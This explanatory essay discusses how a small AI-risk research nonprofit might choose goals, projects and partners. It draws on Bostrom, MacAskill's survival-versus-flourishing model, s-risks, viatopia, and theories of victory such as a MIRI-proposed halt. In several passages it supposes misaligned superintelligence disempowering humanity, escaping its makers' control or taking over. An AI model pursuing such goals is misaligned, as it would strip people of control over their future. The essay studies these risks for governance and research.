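# How a small AI-risk research organisation can choose its goals, its projects and its partners

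## What does a small AI-risk research group have to decide?

Many people who study the dangers of advanced AI work in small nonprofits, outside governments and the companies that build the systems. Such a group has to decide which long-run futures to aim for, which of them its work could affect, what to do first, and how to fit in with other organisations. A well-meant project can make things worse, and the group has little evidence to go on because nobody has lived through the arrival of AI that outclasses people.

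### What such groups want to prevent

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of what the future could be worth. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation recovered, but a regime that wasted humanity's prospects would count if nobody could ever remove it. In his Oxford talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) said that humanity could fail by dying out, or by reaching the resources of space and then doing nothing good with them.

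Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend it to have. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley argue that AI will come to surpass human experts by a wide margin, and that competition will push developers to let their systems pursue long-term goals with little oversight. They add that researchers don't know how to inspect the goals a system has acquired in training. A misaligned system that is more capable than its makers would be very hard to correct. Barnett and Scher regard human extinction as the likely default if superintelligence comes soon. However, in *The Longtermist AI Governance Landscape* (2022), Sam Clarke cites surveys that found broad disagreement among specialists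 about both the size of the risk and how a catastrophe would unfold.

People in the field usually name four dangers, and Barnett and Scher's definitions of them are among the clearest. Loss of control is the case just described, where AI systems disempower humanity in pursuit of goals that conflict with human interests. Misuse means that people cause a catastrophe with AI, on purpose or through carelessness, for instance by making biological weapons. War means that great powers fight each other over AI. Harmful lock-in means that bad values or conditions become very hard to reverse, as under a stable worldwide dictatorship.

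A measure that reduces one danger can increase another. Barnett and Scher judge that a US government project to build superintelligence before any rival would carry a low risk of misuse, since few people would have access to the systems, but a high risk of the other three dangers. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. But if they are even roughly right, a group of ten people needs a more specific goal than "reduce AI risk" to decide what to work on.

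### From values to action

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson of Convergence Analysis, a group that studies strategy for reducing existential risk, propose an order for these decisions in *A Case for Strategy Research*. The first step is values research, in which people work out what is worth wanting and arrive at a high-level goal. Next comes strategy research, the search for the best way to reach that goal, which ends in a plan with smaller goals. Tactics research is the search for ways to carry out the plan, and the last step is to act. People also need facts about the world and better research methods, which the three writers treat as support for every level.

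Their own AI example, with an invented action added at the end, runs like this:

| Level | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Values | What should we want? | As little existential risk as possible |
| Strategy | What would best achieve that? | Less competition to reach human-level AI first |
| Tactics | How can we carry out that plan? | Find ways to build trust between the US and Chinese governments on AI |
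| Action | Who does what? | Former officials and engineers from both countries meet and draft a procedure for reporting AI accidents |

Suppose the group skips a level by never settling its values, and treats survival as the whole goal. It might then help broker a pact that ends the race by giving two governments permanent joint control of the technology. Nobody would die, but the group would have helped bring about a lock-in that it might, on reflection, have feared almost as much as extinction.

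If the group skips strategy, it falls back on unexamined assumptions. Rozendal and colleagues give a common one, which is that when something seems important, you should try to persuade influential people of it. In the example, the group would hurry to tell ministers that superintelligence could decide the balance of power. The ministers might well believe it and start a national programme. Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *So You Want to Save the World*, predicted an arms race once governments saw general-purpose AI as a feasible goal, so a persuasive briefing could do harm by helping to start one.

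Bad tactics cause more mundane failures. A group with the right aim might invite officials who have no authority over AI, or draft a procedure that excludes the accidents that matter most. Clarke notes that one subtle loophole can make a regulation useless, so he divides the last stage into three jobs. Policy developers turn a plan into a text that an official could adopt, advocates persuade the right official at the right time, and civil servants or company staff put the policy into practice. If everyone stops before that stage, the group produces only reports.

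A group need not work through the levels in order. Clarke points out that later work can inform earlier work, because talks with officials show researchers which plans have any chance. A stronger objection is that governments and large companies are intricate, and someone who has spent years inside one may need only minutes to find fatal flaws in a scheme that clever outsiders worked out from first principles. When readers raised similar doubts, Rozendal partly agreed, replying that the real process is iterative and needs a lot of feedback from factual research. Another participant in that discussion suspected that this type of research had already found nearly all the big considerations it could reliably find. The three writers also had an interest in defending such research, since they wrote partly to explain why Convergence should exist. In their model, when research should give way to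 action depends on how mature a field is. People can reject that model and still use the four levels to spot questions a group has forgotten to ask.

### The questions on the 2012 list

Muehlhauser set out to list what a strategist would need to know while he ran the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. His 2011 post contained twelve strategy questions. In April 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity* repeated those twelve and added thirteen more, in no particular order. The questions sort fairly well under four headings.

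Desirable futures get the least attention. Muehlhauser asked whether an "oracle" AI, built only to answer questions, could be safe and feasible, and how anyone could be sure that a team building AI would be altruistic. But he mostly assumed that the goal was "Friendly AI", roughly what people now call aligned superintelligence. In 2011 he had asked whose values should count, but he treated that question as part of designing safe AI goals, separate from strategy. A group that worked only from the 2012 list could therefore overlook the values level.

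Much more of the list is about influence. He asked how hard it is to make Friendly AI, how abruptly AI would improve once it neared human level, and whether anyone can reduce the risk of an arms race or stabilise the world for long enough to do the work slowly. He also asked whether any method can predict technology decades ahead, and said that no reliable one existed.

The questions about priorities concern where to put the next dollar or year of work. Muehlhauser asked how AI compares with other existential risks, how valuable strategy work is compared with direct technical work, and which problems people could leave for an AI to solve. He also asked about differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

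The coordination questions concern other people: how to deal with governments and corporations, how to recruit talent and raise money, how much to spend on security, and whether some problems are too dangerous to discuss in public. Muehlhauser wondered whether even some strategic questions about government intervention might pose an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information.

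He asked readers to name the three to five questions that would be easiest to make progress on. Few did, as one of them complained in the comments on *AI risk & opportunity*, and those who offered views disagreed about nearly everything. One reader thought funding and support was by far the most important question. He saw no time to teach the general public to reason better, and wanted to concentrate on the academics and engineers who might build dangerous AI by accident. Another answered that AI was more than forty years away and the next generation would build it, so better reasoning across society was one of the best investments available. Much of their disagreement about education depended on when they expected AI to arrive. On information hazards, a third reader argued that it was unsafe to leave any problem on the list undiscussed, because disaster was more likely to come from missing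 something essential than from discussing the problems.

Other groups have since drawn up their own lists, and their choice of questions reveals much about them. AI Impacts, another research group, published its key questions in December 2020. Nearly all concern what advanced AI will be like, when it will come and how fast, and only one concerns what present choices can do about it. *Crucial questions for longtermists*, by Michael Aird at Convergence, arranges questions and sub-questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other topics in a tree, and mostly sets morality aside. Barnett and Scher listed about 400 questions on AI governance alone. Agreement has not grown as quickly as the number of questions. In a later essay, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser was still giving career advice that assumed a lack of strategic clarity and consensus.

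### Factors that may help or harm

Some of these questions are harder than they look, because strategists may not know whether they want more or less of something. Bostrom calls this the sign of a factor, as in plus or minus. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Rozendal and colleagues quote, he wrote that for many key parameters "we are radically uncertain even about their sign".

In his Oxford talk, Bostrom guessed that slower progress in computer chips would be better. Faster chips would bring AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and would let people build it with less understanding of what they were doing. But he added that an early gamble on AI might look attractive if some other technology were about to wipe everyone out. He found it very difficult to tell whether economic growth would help or harm. He also imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets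 up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. The secretary may have made the world slightly worse if the list's main effect is to speed up AI.

Further thought doesn't always settle a decision. Bostrom worked through whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. It could bring better medicine and cleaner energy, which favours funding it, but it could also bring new weapons of mass destruction, which is a reason not to. The next step in the argument is that someone will develop it anyway, so responsible people had better get there first, which favours funding again. But the responsible people are already ahead, and extra money would only shorten the time to prepare. The advice kept flipping over several more steps, and he saw no clear reason to think he had reached the last one. He calls an idea that overturns a whole plan in this way a crucial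 consideration.

A made-up example shows how much it can matter whether a group knows if pushing a factor upwards helps or harms. Suppose the group is 60% confident that it helps, and expects to do as much harm if it is wrong as good if it is right. Its expected gain from acting is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the full benefit. If it could first find out for certain, and act only if pushing the factor upwards helps, its expected gain would triple to 0.6, minus the resources spent finding out. This is the upper limit, because it assumes that the research settles the question. If the group is still 60% confident afterwards, the research has not raised its expected gain.

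For some factors, the sign is not in doubt. Bostrom thought that more international cooperation and faster progress on controlling AI both looked good. A group could reasonably start with factors like these, though it would still have to ask whether it can influence them at all.

### An example group

Imagine a nonprofit with ten researchers and a budget of $3 million a year. That comes to $300,000 per researcher, which has to cover salaries, rent, travel and administration. Nobody on the staff holds a position in a government or an AI company.

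Time is the example group's tightest limit. If each of the 400 questions in Barnett and Scher's agenda took one researcher one year, the group would need forty years to finish them. The questions they mark as especially important, together with the sub-questions, make up about 40% of the total and would take sixteen years. A year per question may be optimistic, since Barnett and Scher say many need narrowing before work can start. They also think that AI capable of causing a catastrophe could arrive in the 2020s. The group will leave most of the agenda untouched, whatever it chooses.

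A small research group can produce ideas, such as a danger nobody had noticed or a clearer way to state a familiar one. It can produce analysis, such as forecasts, comparisons of policies, or the design of a treaty clause. It can also train people who later work elsewhere, and give advice, such as a briefing for a legislator or comments on a company's safety policy.

The example group cannot order a company to delay a new model, pass a law, sign a treaty, inspect a data centre or read a classified assessment. Barnett and Scher label some of their projects as best suited to people inside the US government and others to AI developers. The group might write the outline for such a project, but it would depend on someone else to do the work. Its reports also lead to change only if people who don't answer to the group decide to act on them.

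Clarke describes a distinction, drawn by the governance researcher Allan Dafoe, between two models that such a group can use to judge its work. On the product model, research is valuable when people use the solution to make a better decision. On the field-building model, it can be valuable even when nobody uses the solution, because the researchers gain expertise, contacts and credibility. Suppose the example group drafts its accident-reporting procedure and both governments ignore it, but three years later two of the drafters join a foreign ministry and negotiate something similar. That would be a success that the product model doesn't cover. However, a group could excuse almost any unread report in advance this way, so a group that relies on field-building should at least keep track of where its people go and what they do there.

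## Which long-run futures are worth aiming for?

Rozendal and colleagues put values first, while Muehlhauser mostly took the goal for granted in his 2012 list. Writers who have asked directly what the long-run future should look like give four main answers. Some put preventing catastrophe ahead of everything else, some want to raise the value of the futures in which humanity survives, and some want to prevent futures that contain extreme suffering. Others aim for an intermediate state from which society can choose its destination later, with more knowledge.

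In 2011, the computer engineer Wei Dai made an early attempt to list acceptable futures. He imagined futures in which humanity, or at least human values, had survived the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and asked how each had come about. In some, people copy human minds into computers, and the copies either take over or compete with one another. In others, genetic engineering, drugs or links between brains and computers make people far more intelligent. The rest begin with AI written from scratch, which turns out well because its designers gave it good values or because, say, competing AIs find it in their interest to respect human property.

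Dai asked only that a future not be completely disastrous, and thought the question of which future to work towards should come later. His outline therefore includes worlds as different as one where a single organisation of copied minds rules everybody and one where parents improve their children's genes over generations. A group choosing between such worlds needs a way to judge how good each would be.

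### Survival first

The simplest ranking only separates futures with an existential catastrophe from those without one. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule is to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without such a catastrophe. The argument for the rule is that an existential catastrophe is permanent, unlike most other failures. After a badly run century, the survivors can reform their institutions, and they will probably know more than anyone does now about what a good future would be. People who disagree about nearly everything else can also support the rule, since hardly anyone wants to be killed. A group that followed it would aim for existential security and leave other choices about the future to later generations.

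Much then depends on what counts as an acceptable future. Under a strict definition, a prosperous world that stayed for ever at a tenth of its potential would be an existential catastrophe. In practice, people who want to reduce existential risk mostly work on preventing extinction and AI takeover, and few of them worry about a pleasant but mediocre future.

### Better futures given survival

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the opening essay of a series from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes two ways to improve the long run. "Surviving" means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is how good the future is if we survive. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks Flourishing deserves more attention. He puts the chance of survival above 80%, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible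 future.

His second figure is low because very good futures may make up only a small range of the possible outcomes. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that this range holds most of the achievable value on most plausible moral views. A society could abolish poverty, disease and war and still get one large matter wrong, such as how it treats digital minds. They model the value of a future as a product of several factors, so failures compound. If five factors mattered equally and society got each one 60% right, the future would have 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the value of the best one.

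People can still hit a narrow target if they aim at it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers look for those few. Society might likewise come to agree on the right values, or the people who hold them might bargain with everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that either will happen by default.

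Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Phil Trammell, turns the argument into a formula. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well they think things could go. The expected value of the long-run future is then:

P(survival) × (value given survival) + P(no survival) × (value given no survival)

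They define failure to survive as an event this century that practically guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value, so the second half of the sum is close to nothing and drops out. Survival this century is worth little in the long run unless civilisation also lasts through later ones. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody today can change the chance of that, given survival up to 2100. The chance is then the same for every action under comparison, and dividing by it doesn't alter which action comes out best. What remains is:

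expected value = S × F

S is the chance that civilisation survives this century, and F is the expected value of the future if it survives this century and the later ones.

If the chance of survival (S) is 0.8 and the value of the future given survival (F) is 0.1, the expected value of the future is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise that to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the future perfect, given survival, would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as making survival certain, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.1.

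The gain from raising F to 1, divided by the gain from raising S to 1, is S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S). This ratio is above 1 whenever F is smaller than S. The first four rows below use MacAskill and Trammell's figures, and the last two assume that survival is less likely.

| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from a perfect future given survival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
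| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The bottom row is close to the view of a commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, where MacAskill announced the series. The commenter argued that survival and flourishing both depend on alignment, because the future is probably close to the best if people solve it and everyone dies if they don't. On that view, survival is by far the bigger problem. The commenter also thought MacAskill much too optimistic about survival, because the people who have studied alignment longest tend to be the most worried. MacAskill answered that if F is 10% or less, flourishing is the bigger problem as long as the risk of catastrophe this century is below 90%. That follows from the formula, but the ratio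 is small near that limit. It is only 2.25 at S = 0.2 and F = 0.1.

Nobody can check these inputs against a record of past civilisations. MacAskill's post cited two forecasts of the chance of extinction this century, about 4% from the prediction site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters. It also cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16% for existential risk as a whole. Another commenter objected that Ord's figure dated from 2020 and the survey from 2022, and that prediction markets are poorly suited to such a question. The evidence for F is even weaker, because it consists almost entirely of philosophical argument.

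### How far to trust the model

The figure of 36 compares the value of closing the whole flourishing gap with the value of closing the whole survival gap, and nobody can do either. The ten-person example group needs to know what share of each gap a year of its work would close. The two kinds of work would be worth the same if a year spent on survival closed 36 times as large a share of its gap as a year spent on flourishing.

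MacAskill calls doubt about tractability, meaning how easily work makes progress on a problem, the strongest argument against his case for flourishing, and he and Trammell write that if the case fails, it "probably fails here". A country can stockpile masks against pandemics by itself, but rules for AI rights or the use of space need the agreement of many governments. Some people will resist out of self-interest, for instance because legal protection for AI systems would cost them money. If superintelligence comes within a few years, a new field of research may not mature in time to matter.

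They guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so these differences roughly cancel. They also put flourishing's advantage in scale at a factor of around 100, so their guesses, taken literally, would put work on flourishing far ahead. MacAskill claims only that work on flourishing and work on survival are "in the same ballpark", which seems wise given how rough the guesses are.

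He and Trammell find the history of AI safety the strongest reason for optimism. A decade ago hardly anyone knew how to work on the risk of AI takeover, and now dozens of organisations do. However, a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether anyone is safer as a result. The new organisations are good evidence that people found ways to use money and talent, but much weaker evidence that the risk fell. Only a fall in risk, or a rise in F, counts in the model.

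Another doubt is whether people can predict how their actions will change the value of the far future. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a published critique that finds many of his arguments "surprisingly robust", says he gives no evidence that they can. A space treaty signed now might be worse than one that superintelligent advisers could have written later. Some interventions could also either help or harm. If people became immortal, they might grow wiser over the centuries, or the same rulers might hold power for ever. Work on survival faces this problem too, as Bostrom's examples made clear, but preventing a particular pandemic is at least easier to judge than improving the values of the next civilisation.

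#### Survival and flourishing may move together

MacAskill and Trammell themselves explain why it can be misleading to change S in the formula while holding F fixed, as people are tempted to do. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%, while in the badly run world, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%, much like the figures in the main example.

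Suppose a group prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Catastrophes are 19 times as likely in the badly run world, so there is a 95% chance that the group has saved the badly run world. The expected value of the rescued future is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. Saving the world is still good, but its expected value is about a fifth of the 10% average.

The link can also run the other way. MacAskill and Trammell mention that if better software can get far more out of each computer than it has so far, AI takeover becomes more likely, but the best uses of those computers also become more valuable. They think this effect is probably weaker, but admit that this is debatable. The commenter who tied both survival and flourishing to alignment had another kind of link in mind, where the same work raises both S and F, so a group doing that work doesn't need to settle which matters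 more.

#### The result depends on the measure of value

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of their essay on the narrow target, calls a moral view "easygoing" if it rates a wide range of futures as nearly the best, and "fussy" if it doesn't. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, with no upper limit, would think a delightful civilisation that stays in one solar system achieves almost none of the possible value, because it leaves the other stars unused. Someone who thinks a few billion flourishing people are nearly as good as any larger number would give the same civilisation 90% or more of the possible value. With S = 0.8 and F = 0.9, survival becomes the larger problem, by a factor of 2.25. MacAskill and Moorhouse think easygoing views are surprisingly hard to state in a plausible form, but a reader who holds one can accept the algebra and still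 reject the conclusion.

The line between survival (S) and flourishing (F) is also partly a matter of definition. Suppose an AI disempowers humanity and builds a civilisation of its own. The takeover counts as a failure to survive if that civilisation is worth 0.05% of the best feasible future, but as survival with very poor flourishing if it is worth 0.5%. In the second case, work to prevent the takeover counts as work on F.

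Moorhouse pointed out in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that small fractions can mislead in another way. A future worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one might still be wildly better than the present, with far more joy and freedom than people have ever known, even though the fraction makes it sound barren. The model is a tool for comparing long-run projects. It doesn't imply that such a future would be disappointing to live in, and it leaves out the ordinary reasons to prevent deaths now.

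### Futures with extreme suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, focuses on risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, or s-risks. Most of the suffering might fall on digital minds that nobody thinks to protect, or on wild animals that settlers take to other planets. People might also inflict it on purpose, as punishment or to carry out a threat. The moral argument for prioritising s-risks is that extreme suffering is so bad that preventing it matters more than adding happiness elsewhere. This argument is awkward for anyone who puts survival first, because a civilisation that spreads through space could multiply suffering as easily as happiness.

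People who want to prevent suffering can't assume that stopping an AI takeover would help. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* leaves open whether a future under rogue AI would contain more suffering than the alternatives. A rogue AI might not care about the pain of weaker creatures, but humans have also shown little concern for it.

The S × F model can account for suffering if F is allowed to fall below zero. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.8 and, given survival, the good things in the future are worth 0.12 and the suffering amounts to 0.01 before any extra weight. If suffering and happiness count equally, F is 0.11. If suffering counts four times as much, F falls to 0.08. Preventing all of the suffering would then add 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 to the expected value of the future, twice the 0.016 that certain survival would add.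 At ten times the weight, F is only 0.02, and preventing the suffering would add twenty times as much as certain survival. Above twelve times, F is negative, and any increase in the chance of survival makes the expected future worse. The case for raising S therefore depends on MacAskill and Trammell's assumption that F is positive.

The critique of the series objects that its model multiplies factors between zero and one, which rules out negative futures. Moorhouse replied in the discussion thread that he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep the argument focused, and that they consider them neither negligible nor very unlikely. In a note he wrote when collecting the essays as *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill estimates that suffering deserves about four to ten times the weight of happiness. He still suspects, though he is "far from certain", that work to capture the benefits of a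 good future has higher priority, because he expects people to miss chances for good more often than they create terrible things. He adds that s-risks are hard to reduce, and that many specialists now call themselves "clueless" about how to do it.

His argument is weaker against projects that serve several aims at once. MacAskill and Trammell suggest choosing the goals of AI systems so that even a system that escaped human control would produce a good future. Someone who cares mainly about suffering could support much the same research, but would first want to know whether the chosen goals would rule out the worst outcomes.

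### Viatopia and the long reflection

All these calculations depend on estimates of the value of futures people can barely imagine. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. He therefore thinks people should aim for a state from which others can work out how to reach a good future.

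Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is set to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. Society can prepare without knowing its destination, just as a teenager with no career in mind can still get a good education. MacAskill and Ord had earlier proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and people debate what the most flourishing society would be. A long reflection is one form viatopia could take, though society might also reach good decisions without a special period for making them.

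The main contrast is with utopianism, which means working out an ideal society and then trying to build it. MacAskill points out that earlier generations' ideal societies often look dreadful to us, and expects ours to look as bad to our descendants. The opposite approach is to find the most urgent problem, solve it, and go on to the next. Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly later called it protopianism. MacAskill likes much about this approach, but he thinks superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once. Somebody who only fixes urgent problems has no obvious way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become better at handling it.

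MacAskill fills out the idea of viatopia by drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, who wrote of "primary goods" that rational people want whatever else they want. A society's equivalents might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low levels of catastrophic risk, and the ability to trade and to avoid war. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as having many options open, people who are willing to reflect on their values, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. The example group could apply these conditions to the earlier pact between two governments. An expiry date on their joint control of AI would keep the benefit of a calmer race without permanently settling who governs the technology.

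Some of MacAskill's conditions for viatopia conflict. He wants a wide range of futures to remain possible, but he also wants viatopia's institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Institutions that stable are a kind of lock-in, even if they only protect a way of making decisions. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview summary, he compares viatopia to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which fixed a procedure and left room for experiment. The comparison is apt, but it also points to a risk, because a procedure can entrench the advantages of the people who wrote it.

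Readers of Forethought's newsletter raised further objections. One said that most people are unwilling or unable to have the necessary discussion, so hoping for consensus is itself utopian. Others feared that AI companies would make irreversible changes before any reflection could start. Another wondered whether society should keep its options open forever, since a future that looks excellent to the people who choose it might still be narrow and pitiable. But if society never chooses, the bad options stay open too, and each generation has to avoid them again.

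One participant in the discussion thread with Moorhouse compared society to a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, and preferred improving the ship to sailing for one distant island, a near-best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own analysis suggests that an attempt to reach such a future would probably fail anyway. This is a serious objection to aiming for one near-best future, but a much weaker objection to viatopia, because most of what MacAskill lists under that name would improve the ship.

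### Who gave a small group the right to choose?

Nobody elected the staff of a nonprofit to decide what humanity should become. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should count heavily in what people do now. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* attacks it as "billionaire politics" imposed on everyone else. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects on more philosophical grounds, citing Popper's argument that people cannot know today what they will only discover tomorrow. It argues that anyone who ranks possible futures has to guess what later people will learn and value, which those people would otherwise work out for themselves.

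The S × F model can make the worry worse. According to the critique of MacAskill's series, one implication is that if you believe people will almost certainly fail to find the correct moral views, you should try to make sure that your own views determine the future. Anyone confident enough could reason this way, including the people most likely to be wrong. MacAskill says that good outcomes don't justify every means, but he leaves open whether a great future requires a just or legitimate process. A critic who cares about legitimacy will regard that as the central question.

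In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that stories about existential risk draw governments towards speculative dangers and away from present harms, such as surveillance, biased systems and the exploitation of workers. They also say that prominent writers on existential risk favour rule by experts over wider democratic debate. They base these views on their interpretation of one manifesto from each of three camps: MIRI for existential risk, the investor Marc Andreessen for faster technology, and the Distributed AI Research Institute for present harms. This method can show how each camp describes the future, but it can't show that attention to extinction reduced the money or legislative time that went to present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev also say that research on present harms has informed the European Union's AI Act, so concern about extinction has not crowded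 out that research everywhere. Their criticism of expert rule is stronger, because a group that briefs ministers in private can influence a decision without the affected public hearing its argument.

Aiming for viatopia partly answers the objection that small nonprofits have no public mandate to choose the future. A group that works to prevent dictatorship, or to stop governments and companies from making hasty permanent commitments, leaves the choice of long-run future to other people, including people who don't exist yet. Groups with very different ideals could support much of that work. If small nonprofits kept silent about the future, the public would not automatically decide it instead. One of the newsletter's readers was concerned that most visions of life after advanced AI come from the heads of the leading AI companies, who have no public mandate either.

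However, postponing a choice harms particular people. If a slower transition delays a cure, some patients will die who would otherwise have lived, and nobody will have asked them whether keeping humanity's options open was worth the delay. The group also decides which options deserve protection and what counts as good reflection. It can't avoid these judgements, but it can publish and explain them, invite the people who would be harmed to argue back, and write review dates into the policies it proposes so that others can undo its mistakes.

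## What routes to a safe outcome have been proposed?

A group that wants to leave the choice of future to later generations still needs to explain how the world could get past the arrival of superintelligence with that choice intact. In 2024, Convergence Analysis observed that people in AI governance often work from a list of disasters to avoid. Two organisations that work this way may pursue incompatible outcomes without noticing. Convergence recommended using a tool from military planning called a theory of victory, which describes a secure end state and a plausible plan for reaching it.

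Most theories of victory for AI follow one of five routes or combine several. Governments could halt development of the most advanced AI, back one dominant project, or let development continue under shared rules. They could also speed up defensive technologies, or deter each other by threatening sabotage.

### What a theory of victory has to achieve

Convergence judges an end state by whether it is secure and whether it keeps humanity's options open. An immovable dictator who removed every danger from AI would provide security but would not keep those options open. The plan for reaching the end state must be plausible and must tell people what to do. Convergence's example of an implausible plan is to persuade every major AI company to stop at once voluntarily. An unforeseen technical barrier might stop AI progress for good, but a plan that relies on one gives people nothing to do.

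A theory of victory should also be robust, meaning that it does acceptably well in most plausible scenarios. A scenario is one possible course of events, defined by strategic parameters such as how soon powerful AI arrives and how hard alignment is. No single plan is likely to suit every scenario, so Convergence expects a robust theory to consist of conditional plans, such as one to follow if alignment turns out to be hard and another if it turns out to be easy.

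People live with most risks by managing them, but Convergence argues that security from an existential risk requires making it negligible, because otherwise the catastrophe eventually happens. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Convergence wants the expected time to failure to be several hundreds or thousands of years. If the risk is the same every year, an expected 300 years means a 28% chance of catastrophe in the first century, and 1,000 years means about 10%. Few people would call those odds negligible, so the lower end of Convergence's range makes sense only as time in which to reduce the risk further.

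### What happened with nuclear weapons

Physicists and philosophers made similar proposals about the atomic bomb. Before the Second World War ended, the physicist Niels Bohr tried to arrange cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent an arms race. Convergence recounts that he interested President Roosevelt in the idea, but a meeting with Winston Churchill went badly, and Roosevelt deferred to Churchill.

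Albert Einstein wanted a world government because he thought that either a preventive war or a world of several nuclear-armed states would lead to a war that destroyed civilisation. He argued that if the Soviet bloc refused to join a federation, nothing more would be lost, and a period of armed peace might give it time to reconsider. Even Edward Teller, later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, supported world government at one point.

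Bertrand Russell also wanted an international authority with the sole power to make nuclear weapons, but he proposed a different way to get it. The United States was the only country that could build the bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union didn't test one until 1949. In *The Bomb and Civilization*, Russell suggested that America use this temporary superiority to insist on disarmament almost everywhere else. If one or two wars were necessary, he expected them to be brief. Einstein was much less optimistic about preventive war. He pointed out that no military leader had suggested America could force a Russian surrender without a costly ground invasion of Europe and Asia. Even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins, and the victors would have generations of policing to do.

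Bohr's route needed rival leaders to cooperate during a war, when fear of a German bomb had already pushed scientists into building one. Russell's needed the only nuclear power to threaten a war it didn't want to fight. The world ended up with deterrence instead. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but Convergence doesn't count deterrence as existential security, because it works only while the leaders of nuclear powers behave rationally.

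AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make agreement harder. A bomb has one use, whereas advanced AI could cure diseases and make fortunes, so people have good reasons to build it even in peacetime. Only well-resourced states can run a nuclear weapons programme, and inspectors and satellites can often spot one. But thieves can copy a trained AI system, and its developer may give it away.

Agreement could also be easier because superintelligence, unlike nuclear bombs, might escape its makers' control. Manhattan Project scientists briefly worried that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, but the fear was unfounded. A government that expects to lose control of superintelligence has little reason to build it first, even if it distrusts its rivals. The prospects for agreement therefore depend largely on whether governments believe the danger is real.

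### A halt

Barnett and Scher of MIRI, whose research agenda appeared in May 2025, prefer a halt, which they divide into building an "off switch" and using it. The off switch is the equipment, law and institutions that governments would need to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agenda describes how an AI disaster could then frighten governments into a short pause, though they might also pause before any disaster happened. During the pause, they would negotiate a lasting worldwide ban on dangerous development, while specialised AI for biology or medicine continued. Development would resume once researchers had good reason to think they could do it safely, which Barnett and Scher say could take decades.

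Enforcement would rely mostly on control over chips. Today's most capable systems need many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. MIRI warns that controlling chips will become a much less promising method if chip production spreads before governments act. Governments would also have to restrict the publication of algorithms that let people build superintelligence with far fewer chips, and steer key researchers into safer work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft treaty text along these lines. Its drafters don't expect governments to adopt the treaty soon, so they also propose a series of smaller agreements leading up to it.

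A halt avoids the need to control superintelligence, or defend against it, before people know how. The off switch might also win support from people who doubt that AI will take over, since the ability to monitor dangerous projects would help against terrorism too.

The most likely failure is that an important government refuses to join, or joins and later leaves. Each government would fear that a rival was secretly going ahead. Convergence says the necessary coordination would be unprecedented and the historical record is mixed, since efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have worked better than efforts at disarmament. Enforcement could also start a war. Convergence quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

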